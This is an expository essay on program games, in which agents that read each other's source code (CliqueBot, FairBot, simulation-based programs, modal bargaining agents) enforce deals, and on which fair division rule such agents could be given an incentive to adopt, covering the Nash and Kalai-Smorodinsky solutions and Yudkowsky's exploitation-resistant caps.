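# Can a fair division rule for agents that read each other's source code be made to incentivise its own adoption?

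## Programs that read each other, and the choice among deals

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The program reads the other players' programs and then chooses the action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because they allow cooperation where ordinary game theory rules it out. Programs that can read each other can easily enforce a deal, but agreeing on which deal to enforce is no easier for them than for anyone else. This second problem connects program games to bargaining theory, the part of economics concerned with how parties divide the gains from a deal.

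### Games, payoffs and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a utility function. The utility function assigns a number, the player's payoff, to every combination of the players' actions. Players may randomise, in which case they are judged by their average payoff. The payoff covers everything the player cares about, so it already includes any generosity towards other players.

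The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below, with player 1's first, come from Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

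Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting, all of which apply to these payoffs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. (From mutual cooperation, either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting.) Defection also secures the maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do, which is 2 here; a cooperator might get 0. The argument Howard considers the most powerful is that defection is better against either move, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

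So two sensible players both defect and end at (2, 2), although both would prefer (3, 3). Mutual defection is below the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no player can do better without another doing worse. The outcomes (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5) are all on the frontier.

Repeating the game is not enough to produce cooperation. Howard notes that if the players know in advance exactly how many rounds they will play, whether four or forty, they still defect in every round in every Nash equilibrium.

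### A program that cooperates with its copy

In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in identical positions should cooperate, because they will reason identically and so make the same decision. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and looked for a version that did not involve free will or backwards causation. Howard replaced the players with programs, following Ken Binmore's suggestion that one might study players who have their own code written on their foreheads. When the article was about to go to press, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had already reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea in a 1998 book. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its name and a general theory.

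Tennenholtz starts from an observation of John von Neumann's about computers. A program is a set of instructions, and it is also a file, which other programs can read and compare. In a program game each player submits a program, every program receives the text of the others, and the actions they produce determine the payoffs as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one while the others stay fixed. It is simply a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. (The definition needs every program to halt, which Tennenholtz ensures by allowing only programs without loops.)

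One program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's program defects, and player 2 can get at most 2, by defecting as well. Player 2 therefore has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither does player 1. Mutual cooperation is thus a program equilibrium, even though the players are strangers who play only once and no court enforces the outcome.

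The argument that defection is better against either move compares a player's two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. In a program game, the opponent's action depends on the text the player submits, so the argument does not apply to the choice of program. A player who swaps the copy-checking program for a defecting one changes both its own move and its opponent's.

A program can recognise an exact copy of itself without containing its own complete text, which would require an endless series of copies within copies. In Howard's solution, the program is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the first part of its opponent's text matches the quotation, and that the rest is the quotation again, inside quotation marks. The article includes a 37-line BASIC program that does this. A more obvious approach is to run the opponent's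 program to see what it will do, but this fails when the opponent does the same, because each simulation starts another.

Howard also imagined a tournament between five copy-checkers and five programs that always defect. Each program meets every other program once, and both players get 2 for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection. Each defector scores 9, while each copy-checker scores 13, including 8 from meeting the other four copy-checkers.

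The weakness of the scheme is that it requires an exact copy. Howard points out that a few extra spaces in one line would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named the program CliqueBot for this reason. They grant that it is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but slightly different CliqueBots would all defect against one another. Their replacement, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots with enough room to search will find the proof and cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

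*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a method that needs less computation. Its program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The small probability guarantees that the chain of simulations eventually ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extend this method to more players and point out that it works on opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. They suggest that program games could model AI agents that can read each other's code, as well as smart contracts or institutions with transparent rules.

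These repairs matter in practice, but the crude copy-checker is enough for the question of division, because it already shows how much agents can enforce by reading each other's code.

### The same machinery enforces unequal deals

Yudkowsky's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma above, played for four rounds by agents that know each other's source code. If both cooperate in every round, each gets 4 × 3 = 12. If both defect in every round, each gets 8. If player 1 cooperates in every round but player 2 defects once, player 1 gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 and player 2 gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14.

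Both (12, 12) and (9, 14) lie on the Pareto frontier, and both players prefer either of them to (8, 8). The same is true of (14, 9), which is (9, 14) with the roles reversed. There are also deals in between. For example, if player 2 tosses a coin to decide whether to defect in the last round, the average result is (10.5, 13).

A copy-checking program can enforce any of these deals. Tennenholtz's general construction lets one text assign different parts to different players, so both players could submit the same program, which compares the two submitted texts. If they match, player 1 cooperates in every round and player 2 defects only in the last. If they do not match, the program defects throughout. A player who submits anything else therefore faces four defections and can collect at most 8. Player 1 gets 9 from the lopsided deal, so it cannot gain by submitting a different program once player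 2 has submitted this one. The construction extends to practically every deal that leaves each player at least its maximin payoff, a type of result known as a folk theorem.

Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that player 1 should not accept 9. If an agent takes (9, 14) whenever the alternative is (8, 8), everyone who can read its code has a reason to offer nothing better, and it will never get (12, 12) again. That seems right, but player 1 can also lose by refusing. If player 1 submits a program that accepts only (12, 12), and player 2 submits one that accepts only (9, 14), the two programs defect for four rounds and each player gets 8. The outcome when the players reach no deal is called the disagreement point, and here it is worse for both players than either proposal.

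At least player 1 has a good case, because the game is symmetric and a deal that treats the players alike is hard to argue with. Most bargaining problems are not symmetric, and in those it is much less clear what a fair program should insist on.

### Dividing without a common scale

To see the difficulty, strip the game down to what matters for bargaining: the payoffs the players could reach together and the payoffs they get if they fail. Take a case where each gets zero without a deal. With a deal, they can reach any payoffs u₁ and u₂, neither below zero, that satisfy

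u₁ ≤ 1 and u₂ ≤ 1 − u₁/2.

The set is lopsided because, along its frontier, player 2 loses only half a unit for each unit player 1 gains. The frontier is a straight line from (0, 1), the best deal for player 2, to (1, 1/2), the best deal for player 1.

The deal chosen by splitting the gains equally depends on the units used to measure each player's payoffs. Setting u₁ = u₂ gives 2/3 each. If we measure player 2's payoffs in units half the size, they all double, but neither player's preferences change and the same deals are available. The equal split is now (1, 1), which is (1, 1/2) in the old units, so player 2 loses a quarter of its payoff just because the units changed.

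Choosing the deal with the largest total works no better. In the original units, the total is highest at (1, 1/2). Tripling player 2's numbers moves the highest total to the other end of the frontier, where player 1 gets nothing.

The trouble is that utilities only summarise a player's preferences, including preferences among gambles. If a player is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee or water, its utility for tea must lie halfway between the other two. This remains true if every number is doubled or raised by seven. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, states formally that utility functions are fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, so one may multiply by any positive number and add any constant without changing what the player prefers. We therefore cannot tell from the two players' choices how many units of one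 player's utility equal one unit of the other's. Yudkowsky also concedes this, and assumes that some "magical" definition of the fair outcome is available.

One proposal for settling the exchange rate by convention is to rescale each player's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then maximise the sum. Treutlein gives an example in which two players can stay at (0, 0), but the rescaled sum is highest at an outcome worth −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, so player 1 would do better to refuse the deal. The problem is milder if the players can make side payments, which are transfers of money-like utility that let them split a total in any proportion. These payments provide a common unit, but the lopsided problem has no such transferable utility.

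### Two fair rules that disagree

Bargaining theorists therefore look for rules whose answer does not depend on the units. The oldest comes from John Nash, who proposed it in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Write d₁ and d₂ for the payoffs at the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave nobody below that point, the Nash solution picks the one that maximises the product of the players' gains:

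(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Doubling one player's payoffs doubles this product for every deal, so the same deal still maximises it. In the lopsided problem the disagreement payoffs are zero, and along the frontier the product is u₁(1 − u₁/2). Its slope is 1 − u₁, so it rises until u₁ reaches its maximum of 1, which makes the Nash solution (1, 1/2).

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of axioms, four of them, leads to a different and equally unique answer. Let U₁ and U₂ be the highest payoffs each player could get from any feasible deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the Pareto frontier at which both players have achieved the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

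(u₁ − d₁) / (U₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (U₂ − d₂).

A change of units cancels out of each fraction, so this rule passes the same test. In the lopsided problem, U₁ and U₂ are both 1, so the condition reduces to u₁ = u₂ and the solution is (2/3, 2/3). This matches the naive equal split, but only because the two ceilings happen to be equal in the original units. Doubling player 2's numbers does not change which deal this rule selects.

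The two rules agree on (12, 12) in the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but they disagree here. If player 1 had no ceiling at 1 and the frontier continued in a straight line to (2, 0), both rules would choose (1, 1/2). Restoring the ceiling removes only deals that neither rule chose. The Nash solution stays the same because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that deleting options a rule would not have chosen should not change its choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule chooses a different deal because the ceiling lowers player 1's best possible payoff from 2 to 1, which reduces player 1's share from 1 to 2/3.

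The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can give a player more because of a deal that nobody was going to make, if that deal would have been very good for the player. Its defenders think this is right because better options should leave a player better off. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because it also emerges from models of haggling. If two players take turns making offers, and there is a small chance after each refusal that talks collapse, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance shrinks to zero. This supports the Nash solution, but it depends on the haggling procedure, which programs that read each other's source code need not follow. Both rules are reasonable, and a programmer could defend either in good faith.

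The programmers in a program game, however, have a stake in which rule is used. Under the Nash solution, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 1/2, while under the rival solution each gets 2/3. Each player can defend the rule that favours it with a respectable principle. If each submits a program that accepts only the rule that favours its player, and otherwise makes no deal, both get zero. They could bargain over which rule to use, but then they would need a way to settle that bargain too.

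A division rule, also called a bargaining solution, is a function that takes a game or bargaining problem and names the payoffs each player should receive. Both rules above are examples, and there are many others. Philosophers can debate which is fairest, but no referee in a program game imposes the fairest rule. Each player picks its own program, and with it the idea of fairness that the program will enforce. A fair rule will therefore do little good if a player gains by submitting a program with a rule that favours it more, or by arranging its affairs beforehand so that the fair rule awards it more. The question is whether anyone can design a division rule that self-interested players would adopt because they gain by adopting it, and what exactly would count as a gain.

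## Why equilibrium alone is too weak a test

At a minimum, no player should gain by submitting a different program once everyone uses the division rule. Almost any rule can meet this requirement, including rules that nobody would defend as fair.

### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that meet two conditions. Some choice of strategies must produce them, and each player must get at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In a two-player game, by a theorem of von Neumann's, this equals the maximin payoff, which is the most a player can guarantee itself.

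The proof generalises the program that enforced (9, 14) in the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players want the payoffs they would get if player 1 played a strategy s₁ and player 2 played s₂. Both submit this program:

1. Compare the other player's program with this one.
2. If the texts match, play s₁ when acting for player 1 and s₂ when acting for player 2.
3. If they differ, play the strategy that holds the other player to its minimax payoff.

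A player who submits a program other than the agreed one gets at most its minimax payoff, which is no more than the deal gives it. With more than two players, each program checks all the others and punishes the player whose text differs. Conversely, no equilibrium of a two-player game can give a player less than its maximin payoff, because that player could submit a program that ignores its opponent and plays the strategy that guarantees that payoff.

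Program equilibria can divide the gains from cooperation very unequally. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 8 by always defecting. Suppose player 1 cooperates in every round, while player 2 defects in one round for certain and in a second round with probability 1/3. Player 1 then averages 12 − 3 × 4/3 = 8, and player 2 averages 12 + 2 × 4/3 = 14⅔. This is still a program equilibrium, even though player 2 takes the whole gain from the deal.

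The programmers enforce a division rule by replacing s₁ and s₂ with an instruction to compute the deal the rule selects for the game being played. This works for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, and equally well for a rule that gives the whole gain to the player whose name comes first in the alphabet.

The theorem does not cover rules that give some player less than its maximin payoff. It also does not cover rules whose deals require a shared coin toss, because Tennenholtz's programs can only randomise independently. Suppose two players get (2, 1) if both pick A, (1, 2) if both pick B, and nothing if they pick differently. A fair rule would presumably toss one coin to choose between A and B, which gives each player 1.5 on average. If each program tosses its own coin, they pick differently half the time and each player averages 0.75. Programs that can read the same random numbers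 avoid this problem.

So equilibrium rules out very little. It also leaves out much of what a self-interested player would want to know before adopting a rule. The definition only tests whether one player can gain by switching when everyone else already uses the rule and is ready to punish. It does not cover players who arrive with different rules, and it treats the game as fixed, although players may be able to change it before they bargain.

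### Four tests

A rule that rewards its own adoption should pass four tests.

The rule should be *stable when shared*, meaning that if all players use it, none gains by switching to another program. A rule without enforcement fails this test. Suppose a rule selects the payoffs (12, 12) in the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and its programs cooperate whatever the opponent does. A player who switches to constant defection gets 20 instead of 12.

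The rule should also be *safe in mixed company*, meaning that players with other rules gain nothing by skewing their demands against someone who uses it. Splitting the difference fails this test. If player 1 thinks (12, 12) is fair but always meets its opponent halfway, the opponent gets 12 by asking for (12, 12) and 13 by asking for (9, 14).

A rule should give *no reward for preparation*, so that nobody gains by acquiring threats or reshaping preferences before bargaining starts. Suppose two players can share 10 units through side payments, get nothing without a deal, and split their gain over this disagreement point equally. Each gets 5. Now let player 1 acquire a device that would lower player 2's payoff by four units if talks failed. The disagreement point becomes (0, −4), the gain becomes 14, and the same rule gives player 1 seven units and player 2 three, although player 1 never uses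 the device. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the well-known cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value in similar terms. Each player chooses a fallback strategy, and the two fallbacks played against each other set the disagreement point.

Finally, the rule should be *worth joining*, meaning that it gives each player at least its maximin payoff. A rule that maximises the total payoff can fail this condition. Suppose player 1 can either earn 4 alone or help player 2, in which case player 1 earns 3 and player 2 earns 10. The rule requires player 1 to help, so player 1 earns less than it would have by staying out.

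In a two-player game, a rule that is not worth joining is also unstable when both players adopt it, because the shortchanged player would do better with a program that ignores the rule. The tests should still be kept separate because the remedies differ. Better enforcement would make unconditional cooperation stable, but no enforcement can hold a player below what it can guarantee itself.

### Programs that agree but do not match

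Stability is also harder to achieve in practice than in the theorem, because Tennenholtz's program recognises only exact copies. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld gave an example of two programs with the same logic. One programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs defect against each other. The risk of such a mismatch grows with the complexity of the rule, because there are many more ways to write a program that computes a bargaining solution than one that compares two texts.

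Loosening the textual check creates a different problem, because a program can then pass the check and still defect. Oesterheld recalled a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code and the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

Programs in later proposals therefore respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. These proposals are meant to be robust, but nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept comparable to Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who visited the poster for one of these papers found this strange. Without a definition, the best way to judge a proposal is by which other programs it can cooperate with and which deals it can enforce.

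### How FairBot finds its proof

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. It searches in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If everything the system proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots play each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and point out that its reasoning seems circular when it plays its copy. Each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail.

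Löb's theorem gives the opposite answer. It concerns any statement P for which the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". For every such statement, the system can also prove P itself. The condition may look trivial, since we normally trust what a good system proves. But a consistent system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so the condition holds only for special statements. The joint cooperation of two FairBots is one of them, as Barasz and colleagues show:

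1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
3. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, and by step 2 both are true.
4. The formal system can follow this reasoning, because the reasoning uses only the two programs' code. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
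5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots may even use different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough logic in common.

A real program can only search for proofs up to some maximum length. Critch and colleagues show that a program limited to ten characters cannot even prove that an unconditional defector will defect, though a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, are more than enough. They also show that two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory of these length-limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

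The program's default action matters too. Critch and colleagues also study FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the five steps above with cooperation and defection exchanged.

FairBot's weakness, for a self-interested owner, is that it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second condition for cooperating, which is a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot therefore defects against unconditional cooperators, but still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

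### How simulation avoids the endless chain

Oesterheld's grounded FairBot uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations contains 1/ε runs on average, or about ten if ε is 0.1. The chain always ends in outright cooperation, and each program copies the one below it, so both players cooperate for certain.

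The probability ε must not be too large, because it benefits defectors. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional defector gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise. The average, 2 + 3ε, exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε is greater than 1/3. An opponent cannot pass the check by cooperating only in simulations, because its program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

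Robust programs would be of limited use if each cooperated only with its own kind. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proof-searching and simulating programs cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates, and the grounded program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. The formal system can prove this chain of implications, so Löb's theorem again supplies the proof that FairBot needs. PrudentBot also cooperates with them, provided it tolerates the small chance that the grounded program will cooperate with a defector. The exact-copy program, however, defects against all of these programs, and they all defect against it.

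### Which deals simulation can enforce

These programs are all designed for mutual cooperation, but a division rule may select any deal in the folk theorem's range. Cooper and colleagues studied how much of that range simulating programs can cover, which depends on whether the programs have access to the same random numbers.

If the programs share a random sequence, they can enforce any feasible deal that gives every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, including deals that need a joint coin toss. The sequence determines a number of imaginary earlier rounds. Each program simulates all the programs in those rounds by giving them the same sequence with its first entries removed. The simulated programs then have fewer earlier rounds to simulate, so the process ends. Each program then responds to this history of play as it would in a repeated game, keeping to the deal unless someone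 broke it in an earlier round.

Without shared random numbers, a player can sometimes profit by cheating. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, the payoffs are (4, 2), which both players prefer to the (3, 0) they get if player 1 keeps the money.

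Suppose player 2's program keeps everything with a small probability q, and bases this choice on a private random number that stays the same throughout player 1's simulations. However many rounds player 1 simulates, it detects the greed with probability at most q. Player 2 gains an extra 4 with probability q. With probability about q, player 1 detects the greed and keeps the money, so player 2 loses its usual 2. Player 2 therefore gains on average by being greedy, and the paper's general-purpose program cannot sustain the deal.

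A program made for this game can remove player 2's incentive to be greedy. Suppose player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 submits one that simulates it twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return the $4. If player 2 switched to a program that is greedy with probability q, player 2's average payoff would be 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which for any q above 0 is less than the 2 earned by always returning the $4.

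No simulating program can reach certain deals. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. The first two pirates to defect, in numerical order, get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split that leaves all three with 9.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this with probability at most 3/4, and without shared random numbers they do so independently. They both hire the lawyer with probability 9/16, which holds pirate 1 to 9. Otherwise pirate 1 averages 13, a weighted average of 14 and 10. Overall, pirate 1 averages 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others retaliate by defecting, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

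Simulation-based programs provably cannot sustain (10, 10, 10) without shared random numbers, apart from programs that could punish an opponent by refusing to halt. Exact-copy programs can sustain it, because every player can see with certainty that a text has changed. Robustness therefore narrows the range of deals that programs can sustain, though only in some games. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts that each depend on one player's action, simulation-based programs can sustain every deal above the minimax payoffs, except those that need a joint coin toss. The one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has this form, because each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 2 for defecting.

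A shared source of random numbers helps a division rule by letting the programs toss a coin between unequal deals and enforce the result without having to be exact copies of each other.

### Programs with different ideas of fairness

The programs described so far each need a particular deal to target. If one FairBot-like program searches for a proof that its opponent will accept (3, 2) and the other does the same for (2, 3), both searches fail and the players get nothing. Offering a series of deals along the Pareto frontier doesn't solve this, because an opponent that can read the list will accept only the deal that is best for it.

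Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, designed "modal bargaining agents" to deal with this. The name refers to modal logic, which can describe what a formal system can prove. The agents build on an idea from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Each program has its own view of the fair outcome, and it accepts any outcome that gives the opponent no more than that fair outcome would.

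Take a game in which no deal gives (0, 0), the best deals are (3, 2) and (2, 3), and shared random numbers allow any mixture of the three. Player 1 thinks (3, 2) is fair, so it accepts only outcomes worth at most 2 to player 2. Player 2 thinks (2, 3) is fair, so it accepts only outcomes worth at most 2 to player 1. The best outcome that both accept is (2, 2), which they can produce by choosing each of the two best deals with probability 40% and no deal with probability 20%. Each player gets the most that its opponent considers fair, so demanding more would not have helped it. But because they disagree about what is fair, both get less than the 2.5 they would average by flipping a fair coin between the two best deals.

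The programs still have to find (2, 2) by searching for proofs. LaVictoire draws a grid through the payoffs of the best deals, which makes the number of candidate outcomes finite. Both programs go through the candidates in the same order, starting with those furthest from the disagreement point, measured in grid lines. Here the order could be (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2).

At the first candidate, player 1's program looks for a proof that player 2's program will play its part in (3, 2). Player 2's program skips this candidate as unacceptable, so there is no such proof. At the second candidate, the roles are reversed. At (2, 2), both programs look for a proof that the other will play its part, and Löb's theorem ensures that they find one, just as it does for two FairBots.

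Each step needs a stronger formal system than the last. To prove that the other program will play its part in (2, 2), a program must first prove that its opponent's earlier searches failed. Proving that a search within a system failed would also prove the system consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The programs therefore use Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then add the assumption that this larger system is consistent, and so on. Both programs must use the same system when they reach a given candidate, or they may fail to prove that the other will play its part.

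So the players need to start with the same table of payoffs, source of random numbers and order of candidates. If each player's idea of fairness favours that player, any order that respects the count of grid lines leads to the same outcome, so neither has a reason to argue about the order.

A problem arises when both players are generous. Suppose player 1 thinks (2, 3) is fair and player 2 thinks (3, 2) is fair. Both players would then accept either deal, so the order decides between them, and each player wants the order that puts its own favourite first. This is a smaller version of the original bargaining problem. It remains in *cooperative oracles*, a later line of work on the same idea. *Cooperative oracles nonexploited bargaining* has the players take the outcomes that all of them consider fair and pick one that is Pareto-optimal within that set, choosing arbitrarily if there are several.

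One remedy is for each program to accept only outcomes that are no better for either player than the one it considers fair. This always leaves a single best outcome, but it can be wasteful. If two people are dividing a dollar and each insists that the other should have all of it, the only outcome both accept is that neither gets anything.

A reader of LaVictoire's proposal suggested replacing the grid with a list of numbers, each a product of the two players' gains, as in the Nash solution. Each program works out the outcome it considers fair at each product, and the programs go down the list until their proposals are compatible. In the example, a list of 6, 4 and 0 leads to (2, 2) at the second entry. If the products are evenly spaced, the players need to agree only on the largest product and the length of the list. An extra phase at the start scales up what generous players ask for until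 nothing is wasted.

This led to a dispute about how much the players may settle in advance. One participant saw no harm in more coordination, since the programs already shared random numbers and a list of products. If they also exchanged their sets of acceptable outcomes, they could compute the acceptable outcome with the largest product and play it. The opposing view was that bargaining programs should work as FairBots do, between strangers who have never been in contact. On this view, the programs may rely on a natural order of outcomes, because that could be a Schelling point (an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out), but not on knowing exactly what every other player considers fair, because they couldn't learn that from their surroundings.

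A later suggestion partly meets this standard. Each program draws a long random series from the outcomes it accepts, strongly favouring those that are good for its own player. It tests one outcome with each successive formal system. The first outcome that both programs test at the same step will very probably be close to the best one they both accept. The players no longer need a common list of candidate outcomes, but their programs must still use the same formal system at each step, and the series may have to be extremely long.

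## Capping what an unfair bargainer can earn

LaVictoire's agents never let an opponent get more than the agents consider fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky had proposed a stricter cap. An agent should accept a deal it thinks unfair only if the other side also gets less than the agent thinks fair. This is meant to make a division rule safe to use among agents with different ideas of fairness, because opponents would gain nothing by skewing their demands.

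### A deal that is bad for both sides

Suppose that in the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 thinks (12, 12) is fair, while player 2 thinks (11, 13) is fair. (Player 2's deal requires a side payment. Without one, player 2 can get at most 12⅔ when player 1 gets 11.) If player 1 gives in, everyone who can read its code has a reason to decide that (11, 13) is fair. If neither gives in, both get 8.

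Yudkowsky suggests that they could instead settle on something like (10, 11). Player 2 would have got 12 by agreeing with player 1 and now gets 11, so player 1 hasn't rewarded it for disagreeing. Player 2 hasn't rewarded player 1 either, because player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 11 and player 1 gets only 10. Each thinks the deal is unfair, but both prefer it to getting 8.

Participants at a workshop wrote the underlying definition on a whiteboard. It takes the fair outcome, N, as given and requires that a rational agent do worse than N only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than at the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent also does. The definition rules out paying a blackmailer, which would leave the victim worse off than at the equilibrium and the blackmailer better off.

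To apply this, each agent prepares a list of deals. The list starts with the deal the agent considers fair, and each later deal is worse for both the agent and its opponent. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Two agents whose ideas of fairness differ mildly should be able to agree on a deal from their lists. If the opponent's idea of fairness is too skewed for that, the agent falls back on the Nash equilibrium.

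A reader of Yudkowsky's post replaced the list with a function. For each payoff the agent might get, the function gives the most it will let its opponent have. The function must be increasing, so that the less the agent gets, the less it allows its opponent. In Yudkowsky's list, the agent docks its opponent half a unit for each unit it loses itself. At that rate, player 1 accepts any deal that satisfies

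u₂ ≤ 12 − ½(12 − u₁),

and player 2 accepts any deal that satisfies

u₁ ≤ 11 − ½(13 − u₂).

Of the deals that satisfy both conditions, (10, 11) is the best for both players.

Now suppose player 2 is greedier and considers (12 − s, 12 + s) fair, where s measures the skew. The best deal that both accept is then (12 − 2s, 12 − s), so player 2 loses by claiming more. It gets 12 if it agrees with player 1, 11 if it claims 13, and 10 if it claims 14, at which point player 1 gets only 8 and no longer gains anything from a deal. This result doesn't require a common scale for the two players' payoffs, because an increasing function stays increasing whatever the units, although the rate of ½ would change.

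### How harsh the cap should be

Stuart Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky with a more lenient scheme, in which each player receives what the other player thinks it deserves. Player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 11, and player 1 thinks player 2 deserves 12, so the outcome is (11, 12). Both players prefer this to (10, 11). Armstrong argued that nobody can do better as long as neither player may get more than the other thinks it deserves.

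Another reader pointed out that this is Yudkowsky's scheme with the penalty set to zero. If both players dock each other k units for each unit they lose, player 1 gets 12 − 1/(1 − k) and player 2 gets 12 − k/(1 − k).

| Penalty k | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10.89 | 11.89 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 9 |

Even the lenient version leaves both players much better off than when each program accepts only the division its own rule picks. In the lopsided bargaining problem, both players got zero when one program accepted only (1, 1/2) and the other only (2/3, 2/3). Armstrong's scheme gives them (2/3, 1/2).

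With a zero penalty, player 2 loses nothing by making a greedy claim. It gets 12 whether it calls (12, 12), (11, 13) or (9, 15) fair, while player 1 gets 12, 11 or 9. Player 2 therefore has no reason either to make the greedy claims or to avoid them. One of Yudkowsky's readers used the name "pirates" for agents that break such ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Armstrong's scheme does not stop pirates from making greedy claims, whereas even a tiny penalty does.

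The same reader worried about "petty sadists", who place a small positive value on the other side's losses. A tiny penalty may not deter them. Under a penalty of k, player 2 loses k units for each unit that its skewed claim makes player 1 lose. If player 2 is willing to give up 0.2 units to make player 1 lose one, and the payoff table doesn't already reflect this spite, only a penalty above 0.2 will deter it.

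An unfair claim may also be worth trying if the player loses nothing when it fails. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about bargaining between artificial superintelligences (ASIs), gives the example of a player who claims 70% of a pie in the hope that the other will ask for only 30%. If the other player does, the claimant gets 70%. If not, the other player destroys part of the claimant's share until the claimant has 49%, which is the most it could have got with a modest claim.

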